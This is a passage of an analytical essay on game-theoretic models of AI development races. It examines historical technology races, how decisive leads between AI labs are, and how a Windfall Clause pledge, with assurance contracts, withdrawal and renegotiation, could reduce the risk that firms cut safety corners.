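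### Do past technology races fit the model?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical episodes, one for each combination of information and capability gap:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | US–Soviet missile race: high risk |
| **Public information** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

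In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this mistaken belief drove the United States into a risky build-up. In 1961, the United States learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union only 4. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. They also don't show that haste made the missiles less safe.

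The space race fits better. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made him speed it up, and the United States put its own satellite into orbit four months later. An American attempt failed in December 1957, which is consistent with haste but could have had other causes.

The paper offers South Africa's secret programme as evidence that a country can avoid a race by hiding its progress. It says that South Africa completed its first thermonuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. But President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament in March 1993 that the country had completed six nuclear fission devices. The number matches, but fission devices are much simpler than thermonuclear weapons. The episode is also an odd example of a small gap, because the hostile powers that the paper mentions, the United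 States and the Soviet Union, already had thousands of nuclear weapons.

According to the paper, most states without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty can see that they are too far behind to race. That could explain their restraint, but so could the civilian nuclear technology the treaty offers them, or the risk of retaliation if they tried to build a bomb. The model doesn't include treaties.

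The atomic bomb is the example for decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. The United States then invested heavily in a bomb project, which cost 0.4 per cent of its GDP by 1944. The model would predict this if *m* had risen. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, so its enmity towards Germany had grown too.

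These episodes make the model easier to picture, but they don't test it. They were chosen to illustrate the results, and the paper doesn't measure how much safety each side gave up in any of them. A test would need a larger set of races, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

### How decisive is the AI race?

The most direct evidence would be a record of how often the leading AI developer was still ahead months later, and how this depended on the size of its lead. If small leads usually lasted and brought most of the profits, *m* would be high. Close scores alone can't settle the question, because a small gap is dangerous in a decisive race but fairly harmless in one that depends mostly on luck.

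The leading models are close. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's best model 58 points on its index, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put a newer Google model at 60, one point above the Anthropic model that had led in October. By then Anthropic was back in first place with another new model, and OpenAI was second. Such quick changes suggest that a small lead on public tests isn't worth much, though they partly reflect when each company chose to release its models.

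Who is ahead also depends on the test. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model led Anthropic's by 166 to 164 on the index of the research group Epoch AI, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. If software engineering matters most for building the next model, a near-tie on a general index could hide a more important lead. A high score on the index doesn't guarantee good work, either. Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the group's standard for its employees.

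Followers also catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks models that anyone can download, which mostly come from companies behind the frontier. On average, these models trailed the frontier by about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI leads shrink quickly, partly because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. *Against racing to AGI* adds that advancing the frontier may be harder than catching up with it, and that a rival could close a gap by stealing a model. It also suggests that a very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over today's systems but not over a rival only slightly behind.

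But the lag may be longer than it looks. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private tests in October, the gap between open and closed models widened from 3 points to 12. Followers are also short of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

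A firm that always stays four months behind never overtakes the leader, so a short lag doesn't necessarily mean that either firm could win. The lag measures how long the leader has capabilities its rival lacks. Whether that is long enough to win depends on what the leader can do in that time.

Automated research could make those months matter more. OpenAI's estimate that an unreleased model brought some of its plans forward by six months is some evidence of this, but it comes from the company itself and covers only one team. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that AI speeds up AI research so much that a lab working at full speed takes 15 months to get halfway from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists, and only 3 more months to finish. Under that assumption, a rival that was three months behind throughout would be only halfway there when the leader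 finished.

Even so, the race in that model is only moderately decisive. A three-month lead gives a lab a 56 per cent chance of beating a single rival to the commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds by 2.5. These figures rest on the assumption that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, and the contest's decisiveness is set at the level that would make them do so. At that level, the risk of catastrophe with three labs is 75 per cent. It falls to 49 per cent if the contest is half as decisive and rises to 81 per cent if twice as decisive.

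## Why would firms sign before they know who leads?

In the race models so far, the winner keeps the whole prize. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI firms pledge in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. They mainly wanted to share AI's wealth, because they worried that workers would lose their jobs to automation and that most of the gains would go to the shareholders of a few companies.

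Bova and colleagues later added the pledge to the 2013 race model and found that it could also make the race safer, because firms have less reason to cut corners for a prize they will mostly give away. This section is about the early clause, which firms sign before they know anyone's capability. (A late clause is one they sign afterwards.)

### Cheap to sign while a windfall is unlikely

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest treating annual profits as a windfall once they reach about 1 per cent of gross world product, the world's total economic output. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax bands:

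| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band to donate |
|---|---|
| **0–0.1%** | 0% |
| **0.1–1%** | 1% |
| **1–10%** | 20% |
| **10–100%** | 50% |

A firm whose profits equalled 2 per cent of world output would give away about a tenth of those profits. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06 per cent of world output and would have owed nothing.

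Signing early is cheap because the windfall is unlikely and far off. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the pledge would cost the firm about $650 million, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. If the payments began after 10 years instead of 41, the cost would be about $17 billion. If the chance of the windfall were also one in five, the cost would be about $340 billion.

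Signing early is also easier to defend legally. Directors of American companies must act in the company's interest, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the pledge by its expected cost when the firm signs. That cost is small while a windfall is remote, but the defence weakens once one is close. In return for the pledge, the firm might find it easier to recruit researchers and might face less political pressure for heavy taxes or nationalisation.

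In the race model, firms have a different reason to sign. It doesn't depend on how likely the windfall is, because the pledge's costs and benefits both arise only if somebody builds the technology.

### How the pledge changes the race

Let τ be the pledged share of the prize and *w* the firms' donation enmity. A firm values the donation as much as keeping the money when *w* is 0, and considers the donation as bad as a disaster when *w* is 1.

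A firm that wins safely keeps 1 − τ of the prize and gives away the rest, which is worth τ(1 − *w*) to it. Its payoff is therefore

(1 − τ) + τ(1 − *w*) = 1 − τ*w*.

If a rival wins safely, the part the rival keeps is worth (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) to the firm, and the donation is again worth τ(1 − *w*). The loser's payoff is

1 − τ*w* − (1 − τ)*e*.

Losing is therefore worse than winning by (1 − τ)*e*, where without the clause it was worse by *e*. As a fraction of what winning is now worth, the difference is

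*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*),

and this takes the place of enmity in all the earlier formulas. It is smaller than *e* whenever firms prefer the donation to a disaster. The smaller prize has no separate effect on safety, because it reduces the value of every safe outcome in the same proportion.

Suppose *e* is 0.5, *w* is 0.2 and the firms pledge half the prize. A safe win is then worth 0.9, and effective enmity falls to 0.28. With public information, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.72. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, even though it has pledged half the prize.

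### How much dislike of the donation firms will tolerate

The main example in Bova and colleagues has two firms, with *e* at 0.5 and μ at 2. The firms sign knowing nothing about capabilities, and then learn everyone's when the race begins. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 23 per cent. Each firm has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is

0.77 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5) = 0.58.

If the firms pledge the whole prize, effective enmity is zero, so neither gains anything by beating the other. Both take every precaution, and each receives 1 − *w* whoever wins. They are better off signing if 1 − *w* is at least 0.58, so *w* can be at most about 0.42, which Bova and colleagues call the donation enmity limit.

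Firms can be less willing to sign a weaker pledge. When *w* is 0.4, pledging everything gives each firm 0.60, but pledging half gives it 0.575, slightly less than it would get with no clause. Firms give up as much for the second half of the pledge as for the first, but the second half does more for safety. It lowers effective enmity from 0.31 to zero, while the first half lowers it from 0.5 to 0.31.

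The schedule O'Keefe and colleagues sketched is much weaker than a full pledge. Under it, a firm earning 10 per cent of world output would give away about 18 per cent of its profits. With *w* at 0.2, a pledge of that size would lower the risk only from 23 to 20 per cent. They designed it to share wealth while keeping firms competitive, so it's not surprising that it does little to slow a race.

### Why each firm might wait for the others

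Firms might still prefer to let others sign. Suppose that *w* is 0.3 and that each firm decides separately whether to pledge the whole prize. Applying the rule for public information to each firm's own payoffs gives these expected payoffs, with firm A's first:

| | Firm B signs | Firm B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A signs** | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.52, 0.73 |
| **Firm A refuses** | 0.73, 0.52 | 0.58, 0.58 |

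If only A signs, B keeps the whole prize when it wins, and when A wins, the prize goes to causes that B prefers to A. B also benefits from a safer race. The firms therefore face the same trap as in the earlier choice between care and haste. Both refuse to sign, and each gets 0.58 instead of the 0.70 it would get if both signed.

Bova and colleagues solve this with an assurance contract, an agreement that takes effect only if everyone signs, so a firm loses nothing by signing first. If B refuses, A's pledge lapses too, and B gets 0.58 instead of 0.73.

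The drawback is that any firm can block the agreement. This hardly matters when there are only two firms and they have the same interests, but when there are many, a single developer that dislikes the chosen causes or is confident of winning can prevent the others from having a clause at all.

### More danger, more reason to sign

The donation enmity limit has two parts:

limit = *e*(*n* − 1)/*n* + (1 − *e*(*n* − 1)/*n*) × risk.

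The first part, 0.25 in the main example, is what a firm expects to lose, even in a completely safe race, because a rival may win. The second, 0.17, is the value of removing the risk of disaster. So firms that dislike their rivals would accept some pledges even if the race were already safe, because good causes would receive the prize when those firms lost.

Changing one number at a time gives these limits, with public information during the race:

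| | Risk without a clause | Donation enmity limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Two firms, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2** | 23% | 0.42 |
| **Three firms** | 32% | 0.54 |
| **Five firms** | 45% | 0.67 |
| ***e* = 0.9** | 38% | 0.66 |
| **μ = 1** | 42% | 0.56 |

With three or more firms, or with μ at 1, the limit is higher than the firms' enmity of 0.5. The firms might then agree to donate the prize even if they would rather see a rival keep it, because a rival who can keep the prize has a reason to take risks for it. Bova and colleagues nevertheless advise against making a race more dangerous to get firms to sign. The negotiations might fail, and everyone would be left with the extra danger.

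Firms' incentive to sign also depends on what they expect to learn during the race. In the main example, if they expect to stay ignorant of all capabilities, the race is safe without a clause and the limit is only 0.25. If they expect public information, the limit is 0.42, so they have more reason to sign.

The formula gives a limit of 0.39 for private information. This is too high because the formula assumes that a full pledge removes all the danger, but with private information a risk of about 8 per cent remains even when enmity is close to zero. Allowing for that risk lowers the limit to about 0.34.

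### Firms that already suspect who will win

At signing, every firm in the model thinks it has the same chance of winning, but real firms have some idea of where they stand. Suppose one firm in the main example believes it has an 80 per cent chance of leading, and expects the same range of gaps as before. Without a clause it expects 0.69, so it will pledge everything only if *w* is at most 0.31. Its rival, with a 20 per cent chance, would accept a *w* of up to 0.54. Because an assurance contract needs both signatures, the more confident firm sets the limit. The same problem would arise if both firms overrated their own chances.

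O'Keefe and colleagues expect this problem. They call the project time-sensitive because a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign. They suggest, among other things, asking less of firms that are more likely to earn one.

A firm's decision to sign would reveal something about its prospects. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a firm's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon. By the same logic, rivals might infer from a refusal that the firm thinks it is ahead. Bova and colleagues leave out the case in which firms know their own capabilities when they sign, because each pledge would then act as a signal.

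### Who controls the donation

In the model, all firms also value the donation equally. This is unlikely if the winner chooses which causes receive it. The winner might value the donation as much as the money, while its rivals might think it no better than letting the winner keep everything. A safe win would then still be worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *e*, and the clause would have no effect on the race.

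*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* makes the related objection that the clause would mainly benefit the firms' managers and concentrate power in their hands. The remedy is to give control to someone all the firms trust. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest elected decision-makers, outside review and a legal duty to act for the beneficiaries, but they would also give firms some influence to encourage them to sign.

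Recent pledges leave more control with the firms. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The fund will be a limited-liability company within Anthropic. Experts told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that this structure gives owners more control than a foundation does and requires less transparency. OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people.

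Neither plan is a Windfall Clause, and Anthropic's pledge doesn't depend on rivals making one. The pledge is also small by the model's standards. If both firms in the main example gave away 5 per cent of the prize, with *w* at 0.2, the risk would fall by less than one percentage point.

### Prizes that can't be shared, and firms that don't sign

The model assumes that the winner can give away any part of the prize. Profits are easy to divide, but control over a very powerful AI is not, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that their clause shares only the profits. If control makes up half the value of winning, firms that pledge all their profits pledge only half the prize. With *w* at 0.2, the risk in the main example then falls from 23 to 13 per cent instead of to zero.

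Another difficulty is that a state laboratory may refuse to sign, or a new company may join the race after the others have signed. An assurance contract that requires every competitor to sign would never take effect if one refused. Without that requirement, the clause could put its signatories at a disadvantage, since investors might prefer firms that keep all their profits. O'Keefe and colleagues' best answer is for firms to donate shares instead of cash. A firm could then raise money by selling new shares with a prior claim on the windfall. They add that the clause may not be worth pursuing if bad incentives prove unavoidable. Bova and colleagues leave competitors that are not firms to future research.

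### Making the winner pay

When the pledge falls due, the firm that owes it will be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might find loopholes, outspend its opponents in court, or bribe and threaten judges. They suggest making the firm pay the recipients' legal costs and giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the firm in court. They concede in the conference version of *The Windfall Clause* (2019) that the clause alone probably can't stop a firm that sets out to break its commitments.

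In a 2020 critique, *jan leike on the windfall clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that a firm with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for one year. If the clause's drafters had $10 million to make the contract watertight, the firm could outspend them a million to one. Leike compares this with the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's sued two campaigners over a leaflet and won, having outspent them by less than a thousand to one.

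One reply to Leike is that extra money makes less difference in court once a firm has hired excellent lawyers and examined all the evidence. That is fair for lawful spending, but it doesn't apply if the winner can intimidate the court.

A firm might also escape the clause by selling its most promising technology to a company that hasn't signed, before the windfall arrives. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so the firm would still owe a share of it. But an early sale could be for a price too low to trigger the clause. *The windfall clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English contract law, finds that the courts would probably offer little help. They would not undo a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith, and a judge might dismiss the lost windfall as too speculative to compensate, so breaking the contract could cost the firm less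 than keeping it.

Bova and colleagues answer that firms gain so much from a working clause that they have a powerful incentive to find credible ways to commit. That incentive exists before the race, but a firm that has won safely has already benefited from its rivals' restraint, so paying only costs it money.

Doubts about payment weaken the clause from the start. In the model, a full pledge that firms think has an even chance of being honoured has the same effect as a guaranteed pledge of half the prize. When *w* is 0.2, this doubtful pledge leaves a 13 per cent risk of disaster. When *w* is 0.4, the firms would not sign it, although they would sign a full pledge they could rely on.

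Handing over shares early might reduce these doubts, because the recipients would already own part of the firm when the windfall came. The analysis of English law also suggests that a court is more likely to order a firm to deliver a unique class of shares than to pay money. But O'Keefe and colleagues want the shares to carry no votes, so the recipients would still depend on the courts to make a powerful winner pay them.

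## Do firms withdraw once the gap is revealed?

A firm that signs a Windfall Clause early doesn't know whether it will lead the race. If it later learns that it is ahead, it may regret pledging the whole prize. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms "rarely wish to withdraw" from the clause after learning one another's capabilities. If so, the clause would need little enforcement during the race.

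The argument that a firm would want to keep its early clause is that firms often have a stronger incentive to sign a late clause, when everyone's capability is already public, than to sign an early one. But the late clause that a leader would sign is usually much weaker than the full pledge it made earlier. In the main example, with two firms, *e* at 0.5, μ at 2 and donation enmity *w* at 0.4, the leader would do better with no clause than with a full pledge in about 72 per cent of races. Most of those races would be safe anyway, so withdrawal does much less harm than that figure suggests.

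### What a known leader would sign

If information is public and there is no clause, the leader is certain to win. Its safety level, *t*, is the lower of Δ/*e* and 1, and its expected payoff is also *t*.

A clause with pledged share τ lowers the value of a safe win to 1 − τ*w*. It also gives the laggard less reason to undercut, so the leader can raise its safety to

*t*(1 − τ*w*)/(1 − τ),

or to complete safety if that figure is above 1. Whether this is a good bargain depends on how safe the leader would have been on its own.

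A leader that is already completely safe gains nothing from the laggard's restraint. Its payoff is 1 without a clause and 1 − τ*w* with one, so it refuses any pledge unless *w* is zero.

If a leader would be completely safe with the clause but not alone, it accepts when 1 − τ*w* is at least *t*, so the pledged share can be at most (1 − *t*)/*w*.

A weak pledge may raise the leader's safety without making it complete. The leader's payoff is then *t*(1 − τ*w*)²/(1 − τ), which is at least *t* when

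τ ≥ (2*w* − 1)/*w*².

If *w* is 0.5 or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the leader gains from any such pledge. If *w* is higher, the leader loses more from a small pledge than it gains from the extra safety, and only a larger pledge can leave it better off.

Whenever the leader would accept some clause, the one it likes best is the weakest that makes the race completely safe. The pledged share is then (1 − *t*)/(1 − *tw*), and the leader gets (1 − *w*)/(1 − *tw*). Comparing this with *t* gives 1 − *w* ≥ *t* − *t*²*w*, or 1 − *t* ≥ *w*(1 − *t*²). Dividing by 1 − *t* leaves a simple condition for an acceptable late clause to exist:

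*w* ≤ 1/(1 + *t*).

A leader whose safety level *t* would be only 0.2 on its own will sign some safety commitment even if *w* is as high as 0.83. As *t* approaches 1, this limit on *w* falls towards 0.5.

### Why the laggard agrees too

The laggard never blocks a late clause the leader wants. The laggard's payoff is always the leader's payoff multiplied by 1 minus effective enmity. A clause the leader accepts doesn't lower the leader's payoff, and it reduces effective enmity, so the laggard gets a larger fraction of a payoff that is at least as large.

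Suppose *e* is 0.5, *w* is 0.4 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. Without a clause, the leader gets 0.40 and the laggard 0.20. The leader's preferred late clause pledges about 71 per cent of the prize and makes the race completely safe. The leader then gets 0.71 and the laggard 0.57, so the laggard gains more from the clause than the leader.

Bova and colleagues average the late limit over all possible gaps and compare it with the early one. In the main example, the late average is 0.59 and the early limit is 0.42. This apparent advantage for signing late comes from an average that includes the 56 per cent of races in which the leader is already completely safe. The formula gives a limit of 0.5 for those races, although the only "pledge" such a leader would make is zero. In the remaining 44 per cent, the average limit is 0.70. Firms can therefore agree on a late clause easily, but only when the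 race is dangerous.

Bova and colleagues also find that late clauses can be harder to agree on than early ones when enmity is high or there are many firms. With five firms, *e* at 1 and μ at 2, the average late limit is 0.78 and the early limit is 0.93. Before the race, each firm has a one-in-five chance of winning a contest that will probably end in disaster, so it gives up very little by signing. Once capabilities are public, the leader knows the prize would be its own, so it gives up more by pledging it.

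### The pledge the leader has already made

So far the leader could choose a clause to suit its lead. A firm that signed early, when nobody knew who would lead, is bound by a full pledge. If it stays, the race is completely safe and it gets 1 − *w*. If it leaves and the clause lapses for everyone, it gets *t*. It therefore prefers to leave when

*t* > 1 − *w*.

This is a stricter test than whether the leader would sign some late clause, as the highest values of *w* that it would tolerate show:

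| Leader's safety with no clause | To sign some late clause | To keep a full pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| **0.4** | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| **0.6** | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| **0.8** | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| **1** | 0 | 0 |

The values in the two columns are close for a leader in a very dangerous race, and the difference between them increases as the lead grows. At a safety level of 0.8 and a *w* of 0.4, the leader would sign a late clause covering up to half the prize, but would want to withdraw from a pledge covering all of it.

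When *w* is 0.4, the leader leaves if *t* is above 0.6, which means a gap of more than 0.3 because *e* is 0.5. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the probability that two firms' capabilities differ by more than *x* is (1 − *x*/μ)². When *x* is 0.3 and μ is 2, that probability is 0.85², or about 72 per cent.

Bova and colleagues recognise that the winner would want a weaker clause after learning everyone's capabilities, but they write that firms "still prefer the original clause to having no clause at all". Under their equations, this is true for a leader that is 0.2 ahead, which gets 0.60 by staying and 0.40 by leaving, but false for one that is 0.4 ahead, which gets 0.80 by leaving. A leader that would sign a new clause after learning the gap may still not want to keep the original.

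The statement does hold in very dangerous races. When *e* is 1 and μ is 0.5, the largest possible gap is 0.5, so no leader could have a safety level above 0.5 on its own. With *w* at 0.4, every leader gets at least 0.10 more by staying than by leaving.

Even when donation enmity is low, the leader often prefers to leave. At a *w* of 0.2 in the main example, it does so in 64 per cent of races, since in 56 per cent it is already completely safe and loses by donating anything. But a lower *w* reduces the temptation. A leader can gain at most *w* by leaving, so any penalty worth that much would keep every leader in. At a *w* of 0.05, even a modest loss of reputation might be enough. Bova and colleagues' claim is more plausible if firms care almost as much about the donation as about the money, but it then depends on the penalty for leaving as well as on the benefits of the clause.

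### How much danger withdrawal brings back

In the main example, the risk of disaster is 23 per cent with no clause and zero with a full, binding pledge. If the leader may withdraw once the gap is public, the risk is about 3 per cent, because the leaders who withdraw are mostly those who would be safe without the clause.

When the gap is 0.5 or more, as it is in 56 per cent of races, the leader leaves and is completely safe. In another 16 per cent, the gap is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the leader leaves with a safety level between 0.6 and 1. The average risk in these races is 20 per cent, and they account for all of the danger. In the remaining 28 per cent, the gap is below 0.3 and the leader stays. Without a clause, the average risk in those races would be 71 per cent.

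The clause therefore survives where it does the most good. Other races show the same pattern, again with *w* at 0.4 and with the clause ending for everyone if the leader leaves:

| | Risk with no clause | Chance that the leader leaves | Risk if it may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two firms, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2** | 23% | 72% | 3% |
| **Five firms, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2** | 45% | 44% | 4% |
| **Two firms, *e* = 1, μ = 1** | 67% | 16% | 4% |
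| **Two firms, *e* = 1, μ = 0.5** | 83% | 0% | 0% |

As the race without a clause becomes more dangerous, the leader becomes less likely to leave, so withdrawal brings back only a small risk. That risk grows if firms dislike the donation more. In the main example it would be about 8 per cent at a *w* of 0.6, although firms would not sign a binding pledge at that level.

Withdrawal does more damage to the recipients of the donation. They would receive the whole prize under a binding pledge, but if firms can withdraw, they receive it in only 28 per cent of races and nothing in the others. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to share the wealth from AI, so a clause that lapses whenever one firm is well ahead would be close to a failure for them, especially since such a firm is the most likely to earn profits on the scale they had in mind.

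The laggard loses too. When the gap is 0.4, it gets 0.60 if the leader stays and 0.40 if the leader goes.

### Cutting the pledge to keep the leader

Instead of ending the clause, the firms could weaken it. Suppose that the leader is 0.4 ahead, so its safety level with no clause would be 0.8. These are the firms' payoffs for different pledges, with *w* at 0.4:

| | Safety | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
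| **Full pledge** | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Pledge of 50%** | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| **Pledge of 29%** | 1 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| **No clause** | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A pledge of about 29 per cent is just large enough to keep the race completely safe. The leader gets 0.88 instead of the 0.80 it would get by leaving, and the laggard does much better than it would with no clause. The two firms could settle anywhere between 29 and 50 per cent, depending on who bargains harder. The laggard has little reason to bargain hard, because the difference is worth only 0.02 to it and it would lose at least 0.13 if the talks failed and the leader left.

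The laggard agrees to cut the pledge only because the leader can credibly threaten to leave. A leader that is 0.2 ahead would also like a smaller pledge, since cutting it to 71 per cent would raise the leader's payoff from 0.60 to 0.71. But the laggard would refuse, because its own payoff would fall from 0.60 to 0.57. The leader would still stay, because leaving would give it only 0.40.

If *w* is 0.5 or less, any leader that isn't already safe on its own would accept some reduced pledge that makes the race completely safe. Renegotiation can then remove the 3 per cent risk that withdrawal would bring back. Renegotiation sometimes fails when *w* is higher. At a *w* of 0.6, for example, a leader with a safety level of 0.8 would not accept any pledge.

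Signing a weaker pledge at the start works badly. If the firms pledge half the prize early, the leader still withdraws in 64 per cent of races, and the races in which it stays are no longer completely safe. The overall risk is 16 per cent, about five times as high as with a full pledge that the leader may abandon. The firms need a very large pledge in a close race, and they can't tell in advance whether the race will be close.

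Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that Anthropic's planned donation of 5 per cent of its shares could increase as the company grows. In the model, by contrast, a leader prefers a smaller pledge as its lead grows. A pledge as small as 5 per cent does little for safety but would be easy to keep. When *w* is 0.4, a leader would abandon such a pledge only if it could be more than 98 per cent safe without the pledge.

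The table below compares the arrangements in the main example, with *w* at 0.4. The last row assumes that the leader gets the smallest pledge that keeps the race safe whenever its threat to leave is credible.

| | Risk of disaster | Average share donated | Each firm's expected payoff before the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No clause** | 23% | 0% | 0.58 |
| **Full pledge that binds** | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |
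| **Full pledge, leader may leave** | 3% | 28% | 0.68 |
| **Full pledge, leader may renegotiate** | 0% | 32% | 0.70 |

Firms that dislike donating this much would rather sign a clause with a way out than one without. Signing a clause that any leader may leave can't make a firm worse off than having no clause. If the leader stays, both firms are at least as well off as they would have been without the clause, and if it leaves, they are in the same position as without it. A right to leave might therefore bring in firms that would refuse a binding pledge.

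The right to leave can also make the clause worse for the firms themselves. When *w* is only 0.1, each firm gets 0.90 under a binding full pledge, but only 0.81 on average under one that the leader may leave. The leader leaves to avoid a small loss, and the laggard, which would have valued the donation highly, gets much less. In the main example, the right to leave raises the firms' expected payoff only if *w* is above about 0.27.

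Such a right would also have to expire before anyone won, because a firm that had already won safely would always use it. The laggard would expect this and race as if there were no clause.

### What happens to the other firm's pledge

*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a model of how binding agreements begin and end, treats withdrawal by a single party as the realistic assumption, since forming an agreement takes everyone's signature but most treaties and commercial contracts let any one party leave. This matters for a Windfall Clause because an assurance contract stops any firm from being the only one to sign, but doesn't settle whether the others remain bound when one of them leaves later.

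The calculations so far assume that firms do not withdraw once the gap is revealed. Suppose instead that the leader withdraws and the laggard's full pledge stays in force. With *w* at 0.4 and *e* at 0.5, the laggard would get 0.6 from winning safely and 0.5 if the leader won safely and kept the prize, so it has only a small stake in which of them wins. If the leader's safety is *s*, undercutting gives the laggard at most 0.6(*s* − Δ), and conceding gives it 0.5*s*. These are equal when *s* is 6Δ, so the leader can be completely safe with a gap of 0.17, compared with 0.5 with no clause.

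Leaving is far more tempting when the clause still binds the other firm. The leader leaves whenever the gap is above 0.1, which happens in about 90 per cent of races. Yet the overall risk of disaster is only about 1 per cent, lower than when one departure ends the clause for everyone. The laggard has no reason to follow the leader out. It doesn't expect to win, so it loses nothing by keeping its pledge, and that pledge allows the leader to be careful.

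This arrangement would be hard to defend in public, because the winner would be free of its promise in nine races out of ten. It also relies on the laggard being sure it will lose, since a laggard with some chance of winning would object to being the only firm that had to give the prize away.

### Other agreements that lose their strongest members

Lenders and farming communities have faced a similar problem. *Credit Access and Mutual Risk Sharing* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a mutual, a lender that its borrowers control. Members agree to share the returns from their projects before they know which projects will be safe and which risky. Once this becomes public, outside lenders can offer the safer borrowers good terms. As the mutual takes on more risky projects, the safer borrowers have to contribute more to the others, and past a certain point all the safer borrowers leave.

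The mutual can respond as the firms do in the renegotiated clause, by offering its strongest members just enough to stay and dividing the rest. Even so, Lukyanov finds that when the mutual has room for nearly every project, its original members would be better off, judged before they know their types, if nobody could borrow elsewhere. Similarly, under the clause at a *w* of 0.1, firms would do better if they could bind themselves in advance.

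Israel's kibbutzim, communities that pooled their members' earnings, provide evidence of such departures. Lukyanov cites a 2008 study by Abramitzky, which found that more productive members were more likely to leave, and that the community's collective wealth gave members a reason to stay. A deposit that AI firms would forfeit by leaving could serve the same purpose. To keep every leader from leaving, the deposit would have to be worth *w* times the prize, which could be enormous if the prize is as large as the clause's designers imagine.

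OpenAI's profit cap is the nearest thing to a Windfall Clause that an AI developer has abandoned. The cap limited returns to investors and employees, and anything above the limits was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would replace the cap with ordinary shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a letter that the cap had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did now that the field had many strong companies.

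The clause model would predict the opposite. In the model, a firm abandons its pledge because it has pulled far ahead, and a crowded race is a reason to keep it. But OpenAI's cap was a unilateral promise that did nothing to restrain rivals, so OpenAI had no safety benefit to lose by dropping it. According to the letter, the company also needs hundreds of billions of dollars and may eventually need trillions. Firms in the model never have to raise money, so they can't lose investors to a competitor that has pledged less.

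OpenAI's change also partly resembles a renegotiation. The nonprofit keeps control and becomes a large shareholder, and independent financial advisers are to support the size of its stake. It exchanges its claim on everything above the cap for a share of the company's value at every level. Whether the public gains or loses from this depends on the size of the profits. If they are on the scale of a windfall, the old claim would probably have been worth more.

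### When the gap keeps moving

In the model, firms learn the gap once, and it stays fixed while they choose their safety levels. A real leader would have to decide whether to leave while its lead was still changing. For example, a leader might be 0.4 ahead today, with the gap equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.1 when it chooses its safety level. If it leaves now and can't rejoin, it expects (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.50, whereas staying gives it 0.60. It therefore keeps the clause as insurance against losing its lead, although it would leave at once if it knew the gap would stay at 0.4.

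A firm that can wait until the gap settles will leave only if the gap is still 0.4. So a clause might hold for most of a race and then collapse near the end, when firms have the least time to negotiate a replacement. Bova and colleagues suggest that firms may want to renegotiate if they have time. They leave to future research both models with several rounds of bargaining and clauses signed by firms that already know their own capabilities.

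Firms may also be wrong about the gap when they decide whether to withdraw. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag, so the lead everyone can see is always somewhat out of date.

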